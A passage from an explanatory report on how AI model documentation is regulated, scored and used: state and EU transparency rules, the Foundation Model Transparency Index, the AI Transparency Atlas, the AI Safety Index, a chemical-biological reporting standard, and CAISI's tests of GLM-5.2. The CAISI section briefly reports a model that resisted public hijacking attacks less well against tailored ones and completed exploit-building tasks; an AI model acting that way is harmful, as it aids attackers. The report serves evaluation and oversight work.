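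The state laws count the computing power used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning. Under that rule alone, a platform that slightly adjusts a frontier model could count as its developer. New York's law avoids this by requiring a developer to have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself. The Illinois definition is less explicit, so a platform that sells its own fine-tuned version of a frontier model in Illinois should get legal advice.

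### A Dutch company that uses Opus 5 through Bedrock

Suppose a Dutch company buys access to Claude Opus 5 through Amazon Bedrock and uses it to build a tool for processing insurance claims. Under the AI Act, Anthropic is the model's provider and the Dutch company is a downstream provider. The company's contract is with AWS, but Anthropic has the duty to document the model.

The company can assemble much of the Annex XII list from public pages. AWS gives the release date, the kinds of input and output, their maximum sizes and the instructions for calling the model. Anthropic's card links to the usage policy and briefly describes the sources of the training data. The company would still need a description of the architecture and the range that the number of parameters falls in, so it should write to the address Anthropic provides for these requests.

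The company should use the same letter to ask about its own product. It could ask, for example, how often Opus 5 invents details when summarizing claims in Dutch, since the card gives no figure. If the company needs the answer to understand the model's limits in its tool, Anthropic should normally reply within 14 days. Anthropic may withhold trade secrets and can't report results from tests it hasn't run, so a specific question is more likely to get an answer than a request for "all known limitations".

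Questions about the service itself, such as what numerical precision AWS runs the model at, are harder to get answered. Anthropic doesn't run Bedrock, and Article 53 gives the company no right to question AWS as a host. The company has to negotiate for that information in its contract, and a small customer has little bargaining power. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the model, so the company could at least put both questions to the same firm.

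If the tool counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act, a national authority that wants to check it can ask the AI Office to obtain documentation from Anthropic. This includes the languages in the training data, which the company using the model has no right to know.

California's law also helps the company, although it gives the company no rights. Anthropic has to publish its risk summaries at release, so anyone in Utrecht can read them, and nobody has to establish whether a customer abroad is entitled to see them.

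### Whether mandatory forms lead to minimal compliance

Critics worry that developers will write only enough to satisfy the form. The Open Data Institute points out that open text boxes encourage sparse answers, and warns of "transparency washing", where a company looks open without becoming more accountable. The EU form gives some grounds for this concern. It recommends 20 words on the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, which describes nearly every large language model. It also lets developers list forbidden uses instead of intended ones. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 against ten principles, finds only partial or vague alignment, and calls the law foundational but limited.

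A low legal minimum could make documents worse. Anthropic could cut its system cards from 190 pages to 20 and still comply with SB 53, as long as it kept the required summaries. Its lawyers might prefer the shorter version, because the Attorney General could call any extra claim about catastrophic risk misleading.

Defenders of mandatory forms reply that minimum requirements matter most for companies that publish little. New York's legislators acknowledged that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. Forms can also require figures that even the most open companies don't publish, such as computing power and the amount of training data. Figures leave less room for vagueness than descriptions of "design choices".

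Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from developers' self-reporting to independent verification. Audits answer the critics better than a longer form would, because an auditor can find out what a developer knew and left out. But the audits cover only large developers and don't begin until 2028.

The best documents show little sign of getting shorter so far. The Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra cards both came out after SB 53 took effect, and both go far beyond what it requires. That is weak evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI already published long cards and may have other reasons to continue. But the critics' own proposals would keep the forms. The Open Data Institute wants more specific questions, machine-readable answers and compulsory publication. The EU could do the most good by publishing the fields that downstream providers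 already receive. Thousands of companies can already request that information, so it is hardly secret, and publishing it would let buyers read it before choosing a model.

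## How transparency indices score the documents

Developers' public documents are long and hard to compare, so some researchers turn them into scores. Two groups published scores in December 2025, with opposite results for xAI, the developer of Grok. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, gave xAI 14 points out of 100, which tied for last place. The AI Transparency Atlas, by researchers from the College of Wooster and New York University, gave it about 80%, one of the highest scores.

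Both groups scored how much an outsider can find out about a model, and neither tested how the model behaves. They asked different questions and accepted different answers.

### How a company earns a point in the Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses one flagship model from each company with 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, computing power and human labour, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

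The rules are often strict, and there is no partial credit. To get the point for the languages in its training data, a company must list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, give each one's share to two significant figures, and explain how it identified them. Amazon named 15 languages that it had emphasized and did not get the point. Other rules are generous, such as the one for energy used in training, where a company that can't measure the amount still gets the point if it explains what information it lacks and why.

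In April 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit a report answering all 100 questions. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that publishes the scores, puts the response rate at 30%, down from 74% the year before (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

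The researchers compiled reports themselves for six more companies they considered important, including Anthropic and xAI. They used only what those companies had published, searching both by hand and with an AI agent built on Claude 4. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the people on 13 indicators per company, and less on 8. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found.

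Two members of the team then scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company, including those that had not submitted a report, received its draft scores and had a week to send an initial response. The average company clarified or added information on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. This makes the final scores more accurate, but also means they partly measure how much effort a company put into answering.

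### The results

The models below are those in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Company | Model | Report compiled by | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | The researchers | 51 | 46 |
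| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | The researchers | New | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | The researchers | New | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | The researchers | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | The researchers | New | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | The researchers | New | 14 |

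The 2024 range for AI21 Labs follows from a drop of fewer than 10 points. Wan and colleagues also give lower scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28), but only the scores in the table produce their overall average of 40.69.

IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, while the average company earned about 9. It disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million. Because the model is small, IBM probably had less to lose by disclosing this than the developers of the most expensive models would. Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to have used the most computing power come from the companies that disclose the least about it.

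Google objected to disclosing a figure for computing power, arguing that the figure, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could help rivals and attackers work out its methods. This is more persuasive than an objection to the computing figure alone. But the argument applies only to publishing all of these together, and Google earned no points for the model's size and architecture either.

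The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six. This is partly because a company can disclose something for the first time in its report, whereas for the other six the researchers could only search for what was already public. But the seven also scored higher, averaging 4.6 points compared with 3.5, on six questions where the evidence has to be public in any case, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights.

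IBM affects the averages for groups of companies so much that they can mislead. The eight signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points more on average than the five other companies. Without IBM, the difference would be about 4 points. Wan and colleagues don't think the Code had influenced the scores yet, because it came out while they were already working on the scores.

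### Amazon's report on Nova Premier

For each indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon's answer, the score, the researchers' reason for that score and an example of a good answer. Amazon both developed Nova Premier and sells it on Bedrock, so several of its answers describe the platform rather than the model.

Indicator 89, for example, covers whether the developer offers or recommends protections that companies building on the model can use against attacks such as prompt injection. Amazon got the point by citing Bedrock's Guardrails filters, which is reasonable because the indicator is about tools for customers. But AWS also offers Guardrails for other companies' models, so the point reveals little about Nova. The point also doesn't depend on how well the filters work, or in which languages.

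Amazon received three points for Bedrock's automatic abuse detection, which counted as a safeguard in Amazon's own products (indicator 88), additional protection for business customers (indicator 90) and a way of enforcing acceptable use rules (indicator 95). The service may well serve all three purposes, but a reader who sees three points could think Amazon had described three separate safeguards.

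Evidence from the cloud platform doesn't always earn a developer a point. Indicator 59 concerns how a developer labels, updates and retires versions of its model. Amazon replied that it doesn't publish a versioning protocol for Nova, but that Bedrock assigns each model a lifecycle stage. The researchers gave Amazon zero because lifecycle stages cover retirement but not versioning.

Amazon also got zero on indicator 63, which covers the numerical precision at which each service runs the model. Amazon controls both the model and the servers, so it could have disclosed this more easily than a developer that depends on another company's cloud.

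The Index covers developers and their flagship models, so it does not score the pages that AWS, Google and Microsoft write about other companies' models. For example, omitting Anthropic's system card from its page on Claude Opus 5 does not lower Amazon's score.

### Whether companies became more secretive

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, mostly because the researchers changed which companies they scored. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

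Nine companies are in both editions. The average for the eight with exact scores in both years fell from 52.9 to 47.1. With the ninth, AI21 Labs, included, the drop is between 5 and 6 points, about a third of the 17-point fall in the overall average. The rest is because four newcomers, which averaged 21.5, replaced five companies that must have averaged between 61 and 66 points in 2024.

Even the smaller drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition in 2023. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They deliberately made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point by vaguely describing what its model can do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

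The method of collecting evidence also changed. Anthropic and Mistral submitted their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score then fell by 37 points, more than any other company's. Its flagship model had also changed from open-weight to closed, which lowers the score by one point however well the company documents the model.

Some companies did stop disclosing certain details, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither gave the same detail for its 2025 model. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a particular type, but for Llama 4 it gave the chip type and total hours, not the number of chips. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average is, but they can't show how much disclosure changed across the industry.

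The December 2025 edition seems to be the latest, although Wan and colleagues expect one for 2026. An academic journal published the same paper in 2026, so a citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the same scores. Anyone who quotes the results should name the models, because companies have replaced many of them.

### How the AI Transparency Atlas works

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) wanted a method that works without the companies' help. One obstacle is that developers organize their documents differently. The documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards contained 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under 8. A program that searches for a section called "Limitations" would miss the same information under another heading.

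They therefore use language models to find and judge the content, whatever its heading. For each model and each item of information, the process has four steps:

1. A program writes search queries, for instance about how well the model resists jailbreaks, and sends them to the search engine Perplexity.
2. Three language models separately read the results and label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
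3. The label with the most votes wins.
4. The program multiplies the result by the item's weight and adds up the points.

Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total, whereas the Index took its team a year. The weights add up to 100:

| Section | Weight | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception, 4 each; fairness, 3 |
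| Critical risk | 20 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 5; cyber risk, 5; manipulation, 4; child safety, 4; privacy, 2 |
| Model details | 15 | Architecture, 4; overview, 3 |
| Model data | 15 | Training dataset, 7; data processing, 6 |
| Intended use | 10 | Uses, 5; unsuitable uses, 3; users, 2 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Inputs, outputs and token count, 2 each |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, 2; software, 2; energy, 1 |
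| Risk mitigations | 4 | One item |

To see how this works, take three items worth 4 points each. Suppose that for jailbreaks, two of the language models vote "detailed" and one votes "mentioned", so the result is "detailed". For hallucinations, two vote "mentioned" and one "absent", so the result is "mentioned". For deception, all three vote "absent". If *m* is the share of the points that a "mentioned" item earns, the score is

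4 × 1 + 4 × *m* + 4 × 0 = 4 + 4*m*.

The model gets 6 of 12 points if "mentioned" earns half credit, and 4 if it earns none. Mamirov and colleagues write that superficial statements earn less than detailed ones, but they don't give the value of *m*. Over a whole document, a model with half of its weighted items "detailed" and half "mentioned" would score 75% with half credit but 50% with none. Mamirov and colleagues also don't explain what happens when the three language models choose three different labels.

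Mamirov and colleagues refer to 23 subsections throughout the text, but their table of weights lists 36. The 36 weights add up to 100, so the table is internally consistent. But if the program scored only 23 items, it must have used other weights or combined some items. Readers can't reproduce a company's percentage without knowing which.

The largest reported gap concerns deception. Each of the 50 models could earn 4 points for documenting tests of deceptive behaviour, and together they lost 148 of the 200 available points (74%). They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (62%) and 116 of 200 on child safety (58%). All three totals are multiples of four, so each model may have received either all 4 points or none. If so, 37 models earned nothing for deception. But a rule that allows half credit could also produce these totals by chance.

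These losses reflect missing documentation, not deception by the models. The 50 models also include vision models, and a missing deception test matters little for one that only labels objects in photographs.

Mamirov and colleagues also sorted the content of the 100 Hugging Face cards by level of detail, which is more informative than the keyword counts in Chae and colleagues' study. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation results and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but often superficially.

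### Why xAI got such different scores

The two groups probably scored different models. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues don't name the xAI model behind their score, but their review of frontier documentation used the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1. They describe that card as focusing on refusals, resistance to attacks, and knowledge with both good and harmful uses. For Grok 3, xAI scored zero out of five on both risks and mitigations in the Index. If the Atlas score includes the newer card, part of the difference could be a real improvement in xAI's documentation.

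The questions also differ. Here are all 14 of xAI's points in the Index:

| Topic | xAI's points | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 4 | 8 |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 3 | 4 |
| Acceptable use policy | 3 | 5 |
| Safeguards for use after release | 2 | 5 |
| Computing power | 1 | 9 |
| Capabilities | 1 | 4 |
| Everything else | 0 | 65 |

The last row includes much that Mamirov and colleagues don't ask about, such as the number of users, the largest government contracts and protection for whistleblowers. But they give 17 points for facts that are easy to publish and earn very little in the Index: an overview, the developer's name, the version, the release date, links, the ways of getting the model, its inputs and outputs, the token count and the knowledge cutoff. A customer could find most of these on a typical Bedrock page.

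The weights also affect the scores, but they can't explain the gap by themselves. The Atlas gives 49 of its 100 points to critical risk, safety evaluation and mitigations. Grok 3 scored nothing in the Index's sections on risks and mitigations, and a model that scored nothing in those Atlas sections could get at most 51%. To reach 80%, xAI needed at least 29 of the 49 points. If the documents and the standard of evidence had stayed the same, the heavier weights on safety would have lowered xAI's score.

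The standard of evidence is clearly lower in the Atlas than in the Index. For the Index, Wan and colleagues require specific figures and give no points for an answer that meets only part of the rule. In the Atlas, an item gets the top label if two of three language models judge the search results substantive and specific. If Mamirov and colleagues are right that the three safety topics above show the largest losses, then the 50 models together lost at most 116 of the 350 points available for describing their training datasets, and so earned at least two thirds of them. In the Index, companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data and 31% of those for explaining how they acquired it. It seems unlikely that the 50 models in the Atlas were that much better documented, so the language models must have accepted far vaguer descriptions.

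Anthropic and Meta, like xAI, scored much higher in the Atlas than in the Index. Mamirov and colleagues also put Anthropic and Meta at about 80%, while the Index has them at 46 and 31. The gap is 34 points for Anthropic, 49 for Meta and 66 for xAI. The Atlas's easier questions and looser standard therefore probably account for a large part of xAI's gap, and the newer Grok card may account for some of the rest. Scoring the Grok 3 documents and the Grok 4.1 card with both methods could test this.

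Until then, the Index deserves more trust on any particular point, because readers can look up the answer, the rule and the reason for the score. One advantage of the Atlas is that it relies on what a customer or regulator could find online, rather than on a company questionnaire. But Wan and colleagues found that their own agent, though it often found useful material, especially on how companies deal with a model after release, also returned irrelevant results that took expertise to recognize. Mamirov and colleagues describe no human check for such results. Having three language models vote helps with random errors, but it helps less if all three rely on the same misleading search result.

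### Rewarding disclosure rather than safety

A company can score well in either project with an unsafe model, and a false statement can earn as many points as a true one. Four of the Index's five points for mitigations go to any developer that reports having no mitigations of the relevant kind. The fifth is for describing how the company protects the model's weights from theft, or for admitting that it doesn't. A developer that did nothing and said so could therefore earn all five points, while Amazon, which does have mitigations, got three.

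Amazon's report earned several points for unimpressive answers. One was for stating that Amazon doesn't coordinate evaluations with any government body. Another was for describing how outsiders can report flaws in its models, even though its bug bounty terms forbid them to share their findings with anyone else.

Companies can also earn points on the Index for inconsistent answers. Amazon earned one point for stating that it gives nobody specialized access to Nova, and another for describing a private test in which outside customers used Nova Premier for four to five weeks before its release. Amazon may have had only researchers in mind when it gave the first answer, but Wan and colleagues count early access as specialized access, so the two answers contradict each other under their definition.

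Wan and colleagues see transparency as a means to other goals, such as reducing harm and promoting competition, and don't claim to measure safety. On this view, an admission deserves a point because people can act on it. A customer who learns that no public body evaluates Nova after its release can ask for other evidence or choose another model. Without that disclosure, the customer would have to guess. This is a good defence of the individual points but a weaker one of the total, which adds admissions and achievements together.

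The Index also partly addresses the worry about truth, because some indicators reward companies for making their claims checkable. A company gets a point if it publishes the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its tests. IBM and AI21 Labs did this for capabilities, only IBM did it for risks, and no company did it for mitigations. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. These indicators are among the most valuable in the Index, but each counts no more than the one about the developer's plans for future models.

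Mamirov and colleagues discuss a related risk, that companies will write for the score and neglect topics with low weights. They argue that only detailed information earns full marks, that three language models judge the documentation's quality as well as whether it exists, and that comparisons with other companies and over time would expose selective disclosure. Requiring detail should discourage empty statements, but a company can describe a test in detail and still get the result wrong, or choose a test that its model passes easily. Comparison with other companies helps only if those companies disclose more.

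Scores could still be useful if they lead companies to publish more. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hoped the first edition in 2023 would do this, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. But fewer companies took part in 2025, and the large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

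The Index would be more useful to customers if it also published a second total that left out the points a company earns for admitting that it does nothing. This would show how much of the company's score comes from describing measures it has taken, and it would take little extra work because the Index already records the reason for every score.

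## How safety raters, public evaluators and buyers judge a model from the documents

A transparency score measures how much a hospital can find out about a model, but the hospital still has to decide whether the model is good enough to summarize patients' records. Safety raters, public institutes and large buyers all make judgments like this, and they use the developers' documents differently. Raters mostly grade what companies report about themselves, while public institutes run the model and compare their results with the developer's.

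### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance.

The experts worked from grading sheets that the staff had filled with material from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, news reports and public safety benchmarks. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, so the grades do not reflect the cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

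The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey to fill gaps in what they publish. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing policies, and others cover outside testing before release, including any financial, governance or commercial ties between the company and the tester. Those answers could help readers of a system card judge how independent a "third-party" result is.

Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew well. The institute set no weights for the 37 indicators, so experts could emphasize whatever they thought mattered most. It averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the area scores. A score of 4.3 is an A+.

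| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

A company that doesn't answer the survey loses credit because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the experts have less evidence about it in other areas. The institute describes no other fixed deduction. The five companies that answered took the top five places, but companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them. Alibaba didn't answer and finished only 0.01 points behind Z.ai, which did.

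Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, which is very hard when anyone can download the weights. But an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, and the institute recommends that Mistral do so.

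The main limitation for buyers is that the institute grades companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production. Even a grade for one area can be too broad to use. "Current harms" covers benchmark results, user privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use, so a hospital can't tell from Anthropic's B- how well the company protects patients' data. The published grading sheets would help the hospital more because they give the evidence for each indicator separately.

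The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. The experts may well give a developer credit for a false result in its card.

### Whether a card describes its tests well enough

Some researchers concentrate on a narrower problem, which is whether a card gives readers enough detail to judge the tests in it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

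| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test concerns, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Getting the model's best performance | The exact version, the active safeguards, and the prompts and tools |
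| Results | Averages or maximums, the number of runs, and the uncertainty |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the people were recruited, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation | What would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results, and any disagreement |

If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can leave it out of the card and give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the card that it has seen the detail. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria with a badly chosen test, though readers would have a better chance of noticing the flaw.

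*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had helped write the standard. The cards date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. The developers could dispute the findings before publication.

Together, the three cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria Reed and colleagues count in this comparison. Descriptions of individual tests met a smaller share. The best one in the Gemini card met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23. In the o3 card, one description met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. No card gave a sample question, full details of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion.

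These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, the same as its earlier model o1, so o3 seemed no better at virology. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid the improvement because both models were close to the highest score it could measure. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but a sentence about the choice of format would have warned readers.

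Google's chart left out human scores and showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This is much more worrying than what Google's chart showed. The comparison is imperfect because the human virology scores come from the harder format.

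Reed and colleagues caution that three cards from one season may not represent the industry, and they have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. Later cards partly support that impression. OpenAI and Anthropic now both give human scores for the virology questions, but the reviewer of the Mythos 5.2 card still found no account of which results would have changed Anthropic's mind.

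*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes combining a developer's account with data from the test runs and a separate description of the benchmark, including its known limitations. A reader could then see that a score came from the easier format even if the developer hadn't mentioned it.

### When a public institute tests the same model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models itself. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its results next to those of the developer, a Chinese company that released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026. Z.ai's claims in the table come from the blog post that CAISI quotes.

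| Subject | Z.ai | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, compared with open-weight models | The strongest on standard coding benchmarks | Probably the strongest |
| Coding, compared with Claude | Roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use | Significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software test |
| Cyberattack ability | No results | Similar to Opus 4.6, but below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
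| Resistance to hijacking through emails and documents | No results | Withstood all the public attacks; weaker than US closed models against attacks designed for it |
| Refusals | No results | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models |

The disagreement over Claude comes from the choice of tests and doesn't mean that Z.ai invented its figures. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's tests, one on science and one on mathematics, and got the same results. On the public science test GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of moving software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. PortBench separates strong models better because they can't have learned its answers in training and their scores are still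 far below the maximum.

CAISI had found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. According to DeepSeek's figures, that model matched American models released about two months earlier, but according to CAISI's, it matched one released about eight months earlier. In that case too, CAISI could reproduce a score that DeepSeek had reported.

To turn many tests into one figure, CAISI uses a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that the model solves the task is

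*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus's odds of success are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

CAISI's results also call for caution, because it is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, and outsiders can't check a private test. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw DeepSeek's results, so it couldn't have picked the unflattering ones afterwards. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 46% against Opus 4.6's 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from another organization. Neither side's figures establish the model's true level, since each describes a particular set of tasks.

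How CAISI accessed the model matters most to a cloud customer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers. Z.ai offers the weights at 16-bit and 8-bit precision on its *GLM-5* page. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that one. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's service or any cloud platform that hosts the model, and warns that they might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. For example, a platform might add a filter that blocks the biology questions GLM-5.2 answered.

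Small choices in the setup also affect the figures. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 24% for the same model and test, without explaining the difference.

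In that joint assessment, the two institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hosted it. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also ran the American models with system-level safeguards off, so the comparison doesn't describe what customers get.

Public evaluations also take time. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, a month after the model came out. A company that chose the model in its first weeks did not have CAISI's findings on refusals, and Z.ai had reported nothing on the subject.

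### Counting the same claim twice

The most common mistake in judging a model from its documents is probably to treat a cloud platform's repetition of a developer's claim as a second source. NVIDIA, which lets developers try Z.ai's GLM-5.2 through its website, writes that the model "delivers state-of-the-art performance across reasoning, coding, and agentic benchmarks". On the same page, NVIDIA says it didn't develop the model and refers readers to a non-NVIDIA model card. Unless NVIDIA ran those benchmarks itself, it is repeating Z.ai's claim. The news site The Decoder described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on long tasks and usually just behind Opus 4.8, in a caption to a chart that Z.ai had supplied.

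A buyer who reads Z.ai's post, NVIDIA's page and The Decoder's article may think three companies agree, although Z.ai may be the only one of them that tested the model.

A buyer who counts a copy of a test result as new evidence will be too confident in the claim it supports. Suppose the buyer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a favourable result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One favourable result raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent one raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. A copy of the first result adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 75%.

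Knowing who ran the model helps a reader weigh the evidence. Microsoft ran Grok 4 itself, so its warning is new evidence. The Future of Life Institute didn't check the companies' claims, so a good grade for risk assessment doesn't confirm the results in a card. An outside tester's result that appears only in the developer's card falls between these two cases, because an outsider did the work but the developer decided what to publish. The tester's own report, if there is one, is better evidence.

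The platform is the original source for facts about its own service. For example, AWS decides when to retire a model on Bedrock, so the retirement date it gives needs no confirmation from Anthropic.

### What large buyers have published

Government buyers have announced plans for this kind of assessment, but these are less developed than the raters' methods. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. GSA says government staff can use its USAi platform to try models before deciding what to buy.

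ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI will help develop guidelines for assessing a model before deployment, ways to evaluate how staff use USAi, and tools for measuring performance after deployment. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will also select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. This sounds sensible, particularly the testing after deployment, but agencies would need more detail than an announcement to follow the method.

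The federal purchasing memorandum lists the documents agencies should request, but it doesn't explain what to do when the developer's and the reseller's documents disagree, or which to trust on which subjects.

### A procedure for judging a model

The following procedure combines elements from the raters, the reporting standard and the public evaluators, but none of them uses it in this form.

1. Fix the exact model version, cloud service, endpoint and region, and save dated copies of the pages that describe them.
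2. Take claims about capabilities and risks from the developer's card. Note which version the developer tested and which safeguards were on.
3. Take data handling, region and retirement dates from the platform's documents and the contract. If the developer runs the model on that platform, check its terms as well.
4. For every claim that could change the decision, look for a result from someone else who ran the model, and note how they got access to it.
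5. Write down conflicts, and ask the company that controls the fact in question to settle them in writing.
6. Test whatever remains at the chosen endpoint, with pass marks set in advance.

The fourth step takes the most work, so buyers should limit it to a few claims. A company that wants a model to sort internal emails, for example, doesn't need independent confirmation of claims about virology.

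The pass marks in the last step have to be set before testing because people easily accept a result they already have. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for testing language models in high-stakes fields, calls for setting a minimum score for each aspect of a task before the results arrive. Its worked example shows why one average isn't enough. The system averaged 0.92, but it would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on two aspects, comparing methods and reporting limitations. The team admits it hadn't set any minimums beforehand.

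### A hospital that buys through a cloud

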